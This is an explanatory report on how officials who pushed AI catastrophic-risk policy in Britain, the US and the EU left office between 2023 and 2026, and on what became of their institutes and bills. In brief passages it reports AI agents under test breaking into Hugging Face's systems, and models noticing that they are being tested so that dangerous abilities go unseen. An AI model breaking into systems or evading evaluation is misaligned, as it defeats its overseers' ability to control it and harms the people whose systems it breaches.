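# Turnover among officials who championed AI catastrophic-risk policy, 2023–2026

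## How AI catastrophic risk became government business in 2023

AI catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass harm, either because people use it to attack others or because humans lose control of it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this concern in the early decades of computing. In 2023, a small number of ministers, legislators and appointed officials in Britain, the United States and the European Union made it a subject of public policy. By the end of 2026, many of them no longer held those posts.

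### What the risk covers

Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Officials worry most about help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and about attacks on computer networks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It argues that such a scenario requires a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

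Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. That summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had come together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel uses a broader definition of loss of control than Bengio and colleagues do. It includes any case in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even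 if they later regain control. The panel did not predict a severe case. The officials who asked colleagues to take the danger seriously in 2023 had no comparable incident to cite.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the law, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so the threshold is far below extinction.

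Most public argument about AI concerns risks other than catastrophe. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasted the California law's subject with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Bengio and colleagues place job losses under a separate heading, systemic risks, and dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition. These concerns are no less serious, but their politics differ because bias and breaches of privacy already happen to identifiable people, who can complain to a representative or go to court. An official who takes up catastrophic risk must ask for money and attention based on a forecast, and few voters will give officials credit for preventing a disaster.

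### The tools

The mildest step a government can take is to ask companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 the White House published *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to have their systems tested for security before release, partly by independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do.

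In pre-release testing, evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it. They might test whether it can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, or whether it will deceive the people operating it. These tests are becoming less reliable because models now often detect that they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until the public has the model.

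A public testing institute gives the state its own evaluators, so it does not have to rely on companies to test their own systems. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. It could offer expertise, including tests that draw on secret national-security knowledge, which no company can run alone. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

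Reporting duties go further because they are legally binding. Under the California act, a large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These duties keep a government informed but do not let it stop a release. Under licensing, a company would need an agency's permission before releasing a powerful model, and the agency could refuse.

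Whether a government relies on statutes or voluntary promises affects what happens after an official leaves. A statute binds companies until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, whoever holds office, while a voluntary promise lasts only as long as the company wishes to keep it and somebody in government cares enough to check. Three years after UK AISI opened, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The institute's work rested on voluntary cooperation, and the state had no statutory right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment.

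### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary for most of 2023, later called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Like the Soviet satellite, ChatGPT surprised governments, and they responded quickly.

Much of the groundwork was laid in two weeks of May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical. He proposed licensing and testing requirements for models before release, and a new agency to regulate them, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Senators of both parties backed the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, including the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Richard Durbin, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister,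 met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as recorded in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Their joint statement covered risks from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). Six days later the heads of the same companies and leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which the Center for AI Safety released with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

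Industry leaders rarely ask for regulation while warning that their product might end humanity. Because AI leaders did both, politicians could defend raising the subject by citing the people building the technology. The White House secured voluntary commitments from AI companies in July, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October. In Brussels, legislators were already negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's general law on the technology.

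Sunak's government then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed organizations. They included the main American developers, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, and both the Center for AI Safety and groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, whose chief concern is the harm that AI does now.

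Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and named both misuse and "issues of control". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. Getting the United States and China to endorse the same description of the danger was an achievement, but the signatories took on no binding duties. They set no limits on what companies could build and expressly allowed national approaches to differ.

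On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went a little further. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. TIME later described this as a commitment by the companies to share their models with governments before public release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is worded more loosely. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and no company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

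The summit's most concrete results were two new institutes. Sunak turned an existing government taskforce into UK AISI, as announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart on 1 November. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the think tank CSIS, lists both institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and some suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The chair's summary lists both of these harder ideas as matters for future sessions, so whoever held office by then would decide whether to take them up.

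### What each office can do, and how its holder loses it

Sunak summoned chief executives, invited foreign leaders and created a public body by executive decision, without passing a law. A successor could reverse those decisions just as easily. Sunak left office on 5 July 2024, eight months after the summit, after his party lost the general election in a landslide.

In the UK, departmental ministers have a budget, a staff of officials and the right to bring government bills to Parliament. They also answer to Parliament for the government's actions, and ministers reported to it on the summit a week after it ended. The prime minister can move or dismiss them in a reshuffle at any time, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their subject. US cabinet secretaries have similar executive powers, and the president can likewise dismiss them at any time.

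The appointed head of an agency or testing institute works a level further down. Appointed heads hire experts, choose what to test, negotiate access with companies and publish technical guidance, but they cannot make law and have no voters to appeal to. In Washington, they usually leave when a new president takes office, and the new administration can also keep the agency but change its purpose.

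A US senator is one of 100 and runs no department, but can introduce bills, bargain for amendments and delay other people's business. A senator who chairs a committee can also choose the subjects of its hearings. As a subcommittee chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, presided over Altman's testimony, which is recorded in the US Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). Senators serve six-year terms and leave through retirement or defeat. A chair can lose that position sooner, while remaining a senator, if the other party wins a majority.

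In the European Parliament, a rapporteur is the member whom a committee picks to steer a bill. Rapporteurs have no executive power, but they draft the Parliament's amendments, assemble a majority for them and then negotiate the final text with the governments of the member states. On a large law, this can give one person more influence over the wording than most national ministers have. The job ends once the law passes, and the member's seat comes up for election every five years.

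State legislators write laws for only one state, but several of the leading AI companies are based in California. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A bill like this needs the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Congress can displace, or preempt, the resulting law by legislating on the same subject. California legislators can lose their seats in elections or reach their term limits, and ambitious ones often leave to run for higher office.

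None of these offices is secure for long, and in 2023 much of what governments had done about catastrophic risk consisted of promises, plans and new institutions that needed continued support from people in power. There are two views of how much policy depended on the few officials who championed it. One is that individuals mattered a great deal, because the subject had no large constituency and would drop off the agenda once the officials who understood it left. The other is that events and party interests mattered more, so policy would have weakened or strengthened in much the same way whoever held office.

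## Who counted as a champion, and how few there were

Choosing between those two views requires a list of champions. A list that starts from famous departures will show that champions left, because it omits the ones who stayed. The list therefore has to be based on what officials did up to a fixed date, and drawn up before anyone checks what happened to them afterward.

### Four tests

A champion is an official who spends the powers of the office and some political capital on AI catastrophic risk, beyond voting or speaking for it. Political capital means the time, favors and reputation that a politician could have spent on something else. Four questions turn the definition into something a reader can check against the public record:

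- Did the official use a formal power of the office, such as introducing a bill, calling a hearing, spending a budget, signing an order or negotiating a legal text?
- Did the official act before the subject was routine, or against resistance from colleagues, party or industry?
- Did the official return to the subject, with at least two separate acts?
- Did the official name mass harm from misuse or loss of control, rather than AI in general?

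These questions exclude supporters and spokespeople, whom news coverage often treats as champions. Supporters sign a statement or vote for someone else's bill, which demands little of them. Spokespeople announce a policy that others made. Vice President Harris, for example, announced the US AI Safety Institute, but in the same speech she argued for a broader idea of existential threats, one that would include a faulty algorithm cutting off an old man's health care.

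An adviser may understand the subject better than anyone else in government but have no power to make decisions. Matt Clifford, who prepared the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, both relied on the authority of the leader they served. Other officials have power over the subject only because it comes with their job. Viscount Camrose was Britain's minister for AI at the time of the summit, and Elizabeth Kelly became director of the US institute in February 2024. Both carried out work their superiors had already decided on.

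Political scientists study a related figure, the policy entrepreneur. John Kingdon popularized the term in his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon's entrepreneurs invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in a proposal, hoping for a later return. In his theory, problems, ready-made solutions and political moods develop separately, and an entrepreneur joins them during a short period when politicians are willing to listen. According to *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, all policy entrepreneurs find an unmet need and a solution to it, bear the risk of proposing it, and build a team to carry it through.

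Sunak's conduct in 2023 fits this description well. The heads of AI companies had raised the problem, researchers had proposed state testing as a solution, and ChatGPT had made politicians willing to listen. But Kingdon's term is too broad for a study of departures from office. Petridou and colleagues note that an entrepreneur may be a member of an interest group or simply a concerned citizen, and a campaigner who holds no office has no official powers to lose.

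Scholars in the same literature warn that the entrepreneur is often a leftover explanation, brought in when structural causes fail to account for a change. If Sunak counts as a champion because Britain got a testing institute, then champions produce institutes by definition. The four questions therefore cover only what officials did, whether or not it worked, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as a summit.

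### Attempts to keep score

Advocacy groups have tried to measure championing by giving policymakers points for their actions. Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro developed a scorecard at the Aspen Institute, an American research organization, for groups that wanted to know whether their lobbying was producing committed allies, and described it in *Champions and “Champion-ness”*. *Advocacy Evaluation* (Devlin-Foltz and Fagen 2012) includes a sample version for members of Congress. It sorts actions into showing interest, promoting awareness and advancing policy, in ascending order. A member earns one point for attending an event on the issue, two for writing an opinion article and five for starting an initiative or convening other policymakers. The group using the scorecard sets the points, so a total reflects that group's priorities.

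The charity CARE adapted the method to appointed officials, who implement policy rather than vote on it. CARE's *Evaluating Advocacy for Policy Implementation* (2017) describes a trial that ran from 2013 to 2016 and ended with ten officials in the White House, the State Department and the US foreign aid agency. It tracked their work on gender-based violence and child marriage using a scorecard of 29 actions, each worth one to eight points. Seven of the ten officials earned the largest share of their points by raising awareness. One prominent State Department official collected 344 points, 244 of them for speeches, articles and similar activities. An official at the aid agency had a lower total, but almost all of it came from implementation and funding, which CARE considered more significant.

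A points total would mislead in the same way on AI, because a minister who gave thirty speeches would outrank a legislator who spent months in closed negotiations over one chapter of a law. The aim here is to find out what a government loses when someone leaves, so it makes more sense to require that a champion used a formal power and to give no credit for the volume of activity.

That choice does not fix the other weakness CARE found, that decisions inside an agency are much harder to find than speeches. BetterEvaluation's *Week 45*, an account of the same scorecard, also notes that the actions of lower-level officials are poorly documented. It quotes a user who called the scoring "subjective" but "a place to start". A civil servant who fought for a testing budget in 2023 may have left no public trace, and any list of AI champions will miss such people.

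Other methods put more weight on persistence. Campaign for Children (2024), an American advocacy group, scores members of Congress and reserves its top tier, "Champions", for those who consistently pursue children's interests across the full range of issues. Members in the next tier, "Defenders", vote and sponsor bills in children's interests more often than most. The two tiers together had 120 members. In a report for the Gates Foundation, the consultancy Itad (2021) defined the champions it studied as individuals with the power or influence to advance an issue, a definition that includes celebrities and business leaders as well as officials. Itad also suggested scoring champions on influence, alignment, commitment and capability, and found that a small organization could track about 30 of them. In early 2024, Britain, the European Union and the United States together had no more AI champions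 than that.

### Hard cases

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, spent more time on AI in 2023 than almost any other legislator. He convened nine closed forums where senators met executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. One dealt with alignment and "doomsday scenarios", and the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Schumer used the powers of his office and returned to AI repeatedly, but he championed AI legislation in general, with catastrophe as one topic among many.

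Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, count as champions, though their proposals were broad too. They were the senior members of their parties on the subcommittee that had questioned Altman. In July 2023 they held a hearing at which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI might within two or three years help many more people carry out biological attacks. In September they published a short framework for a law that would have set up an independent body to license companies developing the most sophisticated general-purpose models. The framework also covered child safety and legal liability. But licensing was the strongest tool anyone in Congress had proposed, and much of the industry opposed it.

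Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, did as much as anyone to get the AI Act passed. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, to regulate particular uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Breton argued for it mostly on grounds of trust, rights and a single European market, so he does not meet the subject criterion. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, narrowly qualifies. In September 2023 she quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament, and in January 2024 the Commission founded an AI Office whose duties would include supervising the most capable models.

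Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, counts as a champion although he never had a vote in any legislature. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* that warned of a race toward "God-like AI". Two months later the government made him chair of the taskforce that became UK AISI. As chair he had £100 million of initial public funding to draw on, recruited researchers from the leading laboratories and negotiated with companies for access to their models. He qualifies because he used these formal powers on a danger he had named before his appointment, whereas an adviser with the same opinions but no organization to run would not.

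Greg Clark, a Conservative who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, nearly counts as a champion. His committee's August 2023 report pressed the government to legislate, but existential risk was just one of the twelve AI challenges it named, as it was one of many topics at Schumer's forums.

### The list in April 2024

Nineteen officials pass the four tests based on their records through the end of April 2024. Ten pass clearly, and the other nine are judgment calls that another reader might decide differently. The table includes all nineteen, regardless of what happened to them later.

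| Official | Office | Party | Main act | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister, UK | Conservative | Hosted the Bletchley summit and founded UK AISI, November 2023 | |
| Michelle Donelan | Technology secretary, UK | Conservative | Ran the department behind the summit; signed a testing agreement with the US, April 2024 | Partly assigned work |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, UK AISI | None | Built the state's own team of model testers, from June 2023 | |
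| Ursula von der Leyen | President, European Commission | European People's Party | Founded the European AI Office, January 2024 | Office has a general remit |
| Dragoș Tudorache | Member of the European Parliament, Romania | Renew Europe | Negotiated the AI Act's duties for models posing systemic risk, December 2023 | |
| Brando Benifei | Member of the European Parliament, Italy | Socialists and Democrats | Negotiated the same text as co-rapporteur | Chiefly concerned with rights |
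| Joe Biden | President, US | Democrat | Ordered developers of the largest models to report safety tests, October 2023 | Order covered AI in general |
| Gina Raimondo | Commerce secretary, US | Democrat | Set up the US AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | |
| Mitt Romney | Senator, Utah | Republican | Led a framework on extreme AI risks, April 2024 | |
| Jack Reed | Senator, Rhode Island | Democrat | Co-wrote Romney's framework | One act |
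| Jerry Moran | Senator, Kansas | Republican | Co-wrote Romney's framework | One act |
| Angus King | Senator, Maine | Independent | Co-wrote Romney's framework | One act |
| Richard Blumenthal | Senator, Connecticut | Democrat | Proposed a licensing body for advanced models, September 2023 | |
| Josh Hawley | Senator, Missouri | Republican | Proposed the same body with Blumenthal | |
| Ed Markey | Senator, Massachusetts | Democrat | Sponsored bills on AI in nuclear launch and on AI-assisted biological threats, April and July 2023 | |
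| Ted Budd | Senator, North Carolina | Republican | Joined Markey on two biological-threat bills, July 2023 | Both bills came together |
| Ted Lieu | Representative, California | Democrat | Sponsored the House bill on AI in nuclear launch, April 2023 | |
| Anna Eshoo | Representative, California | Democrat | Sponsored a House bill on AI and biological threats, July 2023 | Most of her AI work lay elsewhere |
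| Scott Wiener | State senator, California | Democrat | Introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, February 2024 | |

This report counts Reed, Moran and King as champions, although each had only one relevant act and a stricter count would exclude them. They are included because that act was a joint proposal they helped write, which is more than signing a letter. Romney had already helped lead a Senate hearing in September 2023 on threats from advanced technology.

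The list also excludes Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican who backed Lieu's bill on nuclear launch, because he resigned from the House in March 2024, a few weeks before the list's date.

### How many people

Concentration is the degree to which action on an issue depends on few people, or on people who would leave office together, and a head count is its simplest measure. Fourteen of the nineteen champions held seats in the House of Commons, the European Parliament or the US Congress. They included ten of the 535 members of Congress and two of the 650 members of the Commons, both of whom sat in the same cabinet. No British MP outside the government passes the tests, so a change of government would leave the Commons with no champion in a position of power.

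The American champions were spread more widely. Eight were Democrats, four were Republicans and one was an independent, and no single election could have removed all of them.

Supporters were scarce too. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, looked for any sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the end of 2024, and found only Lieu. That changed quickly in Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group, began contacting parliamentarians in late 2024 with no existing contacts. It asked them to endorse ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. (Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans.)

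The list passed 100 names in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the parliaments and assemblies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. lgonza reports that nearly half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. The analysis comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, so its praise for the campaign warrants some caution, but the names on the list are public.

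Signing a statement doesn't make someone a champion, but it widens the pool from which champions come. By 2026 a few British legislators had begun to use their powers. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, as leading the effort in the House of Lords. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment in March 2026 that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI models in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sobel passes all four tests because he used his powers as a legislator twice, on a catastrophic danger and against the wishes of his own party's government.

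More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister in support of the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI also lists as a supporter Viscount Camrose, whose work as minister for AI in 2023 had been assigned to him. People often stay concerned after leaving office, but former ministers cannot instruct officials or spend a budget. The campaigners also had to compete for the attention of serving ministers, who by lgonza's count had more than 530 meetings with the AI industry about AI policy over roughly the same period.

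The number of champions in Congress grew later, as members introduced bills. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had no part in the senator's framework, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), which Lieu's office republished. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The same day Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican,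 introduced a much milder bill on voluntary standards for AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

### Who led the major acts

A head count gives equal weight to a president and a junior member of Congress, which counting acts corrects. Twelve acts between April 2023 and April 2024 stand out. Sunak's government set up the taskforce on frontier AI, held the Bletchley summit and founded the UK AI Safety Institute. Biden's administration secured the voluntary commitments, issued the executive order and created the US AI Safety Institute. Tudorache and Benifei negotiated the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The other five were the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the Romney framework, the bill on nuclear launch, the bill on biological threats and SB 1047.

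Two people, Sunak and Biden, led six of the twelve acts. Those six and the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March, were the only seven that had gone beyond a proposal by the end of April 2024. Legislators outside Brussels had produced frameworks and bills, but none had become law.

This measure depends on judgment. Treating the taskforce and UK AISI as one institution would make the count eleven acts, and crediting the American institute to Raimondo would leave Biden with two. The measure also credits heads of government for work that others did. None of these adjustments would change the main result much, since the work would still belong to two administrations.

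### Who would leave together

Two groups of officials can have the same average risk of leaving but very different risks of all leaving at once. Suppose an issue has ten champions, each with a 30% chance of losing office in a given period. On average, three will leave. If the departures are independent, the chance that all ten leave is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten instead serve in one government that has a 30% chance of falling, the average is still three, but either none or all of them leave, and the chance of losing all ten is 30%.

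Most real cases lie between these extremes. If five champions serve in each of two governments, and each government independently has a 30% chance of losing all five, the chance of losing all ten is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

| Arrangement of ten champions | Average number lost | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing at least five | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 3 | 2.8% | 15% | 0.0006% |
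| Five in each of two governments | 3 | 49% | 51% | 9% |
| All in one government | 3 | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The variance measures how widely the number of departures spreads around its average. For *n* people who each have a probability *p* of leaving, it is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *ρ* is the average correlation between any two departures. With ten people and a 30% risk, the variance is 2.1 when *ρ* is zero and 21 when *ρ* is one. Recruiting more champions from the same government raises *n* but barely changes *ρ*, while recruiting from the opposition lowers it.

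The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of British Conservatives, had more than 130 MPs at its peak, about 37% of the parliamentary party. lgonza reports that the 2024 election cut it to 49. It has since recovered to about 80. All its members belonged to one party, so the caucus shrank when that party lost about two-thirds of its MPs, though environmentalists did no worse than their colleagues. ControlAI's list, by contrast, draws on every large party.

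The AI champions of April 2024 most resembled the middle row of the table, at least if one counts acts, but a 30% risk was too low for them. Labour had led the Conservatives by around 20 points in British polls for months, and Biden faced a close election. Six of the seven most advanced acts depended on these two governments. As a rough guess, if Sunak had a 90% chance of losing power and the Democrats had a 50% chance, there was a 45% chance that all six acts would lose their political sponsors within a year.

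Thirteen of the nineteen champions also held posts that depended on one of three elections: the European elections due in June 2024, the American ones due that November, and a British one due by January 2025. Of the other six, Reed, Moran, Blumenthal, Markey and Budd had Senate terms running to 2027 or later, and Hogarth's post had no fixed link to an election.

### Losses compared with ordinary turnover

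By the end of January 2025, seven of the nineteen (37%) had left the office they had used for the issue: Sunak, Donelan, Biden, Raimondo, Romney, Eshoo and Tudorache. Four of the ten who clearly pass the tests had left, so the borderline names make little difference to the rate. Whether the rate is high depends on how many of their colleagues left in the same year.

A record 350 of Britain's 650 MPs left at the 2024 election; 218 were defeated and 132 stood down, according to the chapter *Candidates and MPs* (2025). PoliticsHome counts 335 new members and 15 returning after an absence. Conservatives made up 75 of the 132 who stood down, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

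Turnover in the European Parliament was about as high. *Diputats al Parlament Europeu (2024-2029)* (Mácsai, 2024) reports that 362 of the 719 members had never held a seat there. The share of new members varied a good deal by country. Tudorache left Romania's delegation, where 42% of members were new, while Benifei kept his seat in Italy's, where 61% were new.

Congress changes more slowly. Members first elected in November 2024 made up 14.1% of the House and 12% of the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Many departures are voluntary. The service's *Congressional Careers* (2025) reports that since 1900, an average of about 11.6% of representatives in each Congress have not sought re-election.

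| Legislature | Turnover in 2024 | Champions who lost or gave up their seats |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 54% departed | 1 of 2 (Donelan) |
| European Parliament | 50% were new | 1 of 2 (Tudorache) |
| US House | 14% were new | 1 of 2 (Eshoo) |
| US Senate | 12% were new | 1 of 8 (Romney) |

At these rates, the fourteen champions with seats would have been expected to lose 3.3 of them, and they lost four. The comparison is rough because fourteen people are too few for precision, and the figures for Brussels and Washington count arrivals, which only approximate departures. Nothing here suggests that taking up AI catastrophic risk shortened a legislator's career, or that voters noticed it.

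The excess turnover was in the executive. Sunak kept his seat in Parliament but lost the premiership, and all four of the British and American politicians who had run governments or departments left those posts within nine months. That is also ordinary, since a defeated government loses all its ministers, but these four had done an unusually large share of the work. All seven of the acts that had gone beyond a proposal lost at least one of their political leaders, and six had no leader still in the elected or cabinet post they had held while leading the work. The five proposals still waiting in American legislatures each had at least one sponsor still in office.

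## Electoral defeat and reshuffles: Britain from Sunak to Burnham

Sunak and Donelan, Britain's two elected champions, both lost their posts in the general election of July 2024. An electoral defeat replaces the whole government. The winning party has its own manifesto, and by convention its ministers cannot read the papers of a government from another party. A reshuffle, such as Britain's in 2025, moves individual ministers while the same party stays in power. The new minister can read the files and works with the same civil servants, but must decide how hard to pursue promises someone else made. In July 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister without a general election, a change somewhere between a defeat and a reshuffle.

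### What Sunak built

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in early 2023 and put Donelan in charge of it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes the department as an attempt to give science and technology their own place in Cabinet, rather than leave them to ministers for business, education or culture.

DSIT became responsible for the government's work on AI catastrophic risk, including Hogarth's Frontier AI Taskforce and later UK AISI. Its officials ran the Bletchley summit with Clifford. According to TIME, UK AISI had ten times the funding of its American counterpart by the summer of 2024.

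At Bletchley, Sunak told reporters that people in the industry disagreed about the dangers of AI, but that the risk might be on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, so leaders had a duty to act, according to a news report on Newswav. He did not think this justified a law, and Quartz noted at the time that Britain had no plans for specific AI legislation. In 2024, DSIT argued that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks, quickly become outdated and stifle innovation.

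That was a reasonable position in 2023. Nobody had tested enough models to know which tests a law should require, and a badly drafted statute is hard to correct. But it left UK AISI with only the access companies chose to give it. Sunak's limited time probably mattered as well as his principles. In *From Sunak to Starmer*, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Nover that Sunak "saw AI as a way to build a legacy in a short time" and cared personally about the issue. A prime minister with little time left can found an institute in months, whereas Britain's last big technology law, the Online Safety Act, took six years from proposal to signature.

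### Who left in July 2024, and what Labour had promised

Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, lost his job along with Sunak, Donelan and the rest of the government. Hogarth, an appointee, carried on as chair of UK AISI, and the institute kept its staff.

Clifford also stayed, but worked on a different subject. Peter Kyle, Labour's new technology secretary, commissioned him to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Clifford became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. The plan appeared in January 2025 and set out how Britain could become an "AI Superpower" by 2030. The election had removed the politicians but left most of the experts in place, and the new government could direct their work toward economic growth.

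Labour promised to be tougher on AI companies than Sunak had been. Its manifesto called for "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computing's *IT Essentials*. Kyle had gone further in opposition, telling the BBC in February 2024 that Labour would replace the companies' voluntary agreements to share information with a "statutory code" and legally require them to give the government their test results. The newsletter Transformer reported that he had also promised to put UK AISI on "a statutory footing".

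The promised legal duty to share test results would have bound the companies. A statutory footing would have protected the institute, because ministers would have needed Parliament's agreement to abolish it or change its basic purpose. Sunak's government had introduced neither measure.

Transformer expected the new rules to turn existing promises into law. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, developers had promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to publish plans for handling them. Civil servants at DSIT had begun drafting legislation for Labour before the election, according to Politico, as cited by Transformer. So voters replaced a government that had championed the issue with one that had a stronger legislative program on it, a large majority and a draft under way.

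### How the bill slipped

Starmer's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, set out the bills his new government planned to pass in the coming session of Parliament. Nover reports that the government had expected to include an AI bill but pulled it at the last minute without giving a reason. Instead, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond recorded the same day in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers. The speech named no AI bill and gave no date for one.

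One technology executive, speaking to the *Financial Times* and quoted by Nover, suspected that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". Reiners offered a more mundane explanation, that each department gets only a few bills per session and AI ranked below DSIT's other business. The speech did include bills on cybersecurity and digital information, which fits his account. Both explanations may be true, since a government more worried about AI catastrophe would have made the AI bill one of DSIT's few.

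Kyle said on 26 July that the government remained committed to legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). Ministers then planned a short bill for autumn 2024, but it did not appear that season. It would have required companies developing frontier models to share them with UK AISI for testing, which was the core of what Kyle had promised.

Early in 2025 the government postponed the bill until the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared a backlash from it. This explanation is plausible because most of the companies the bill would have bound are American. It also means that the US election had begun to shape a British bill, even though the minister responsible for it had not changed.

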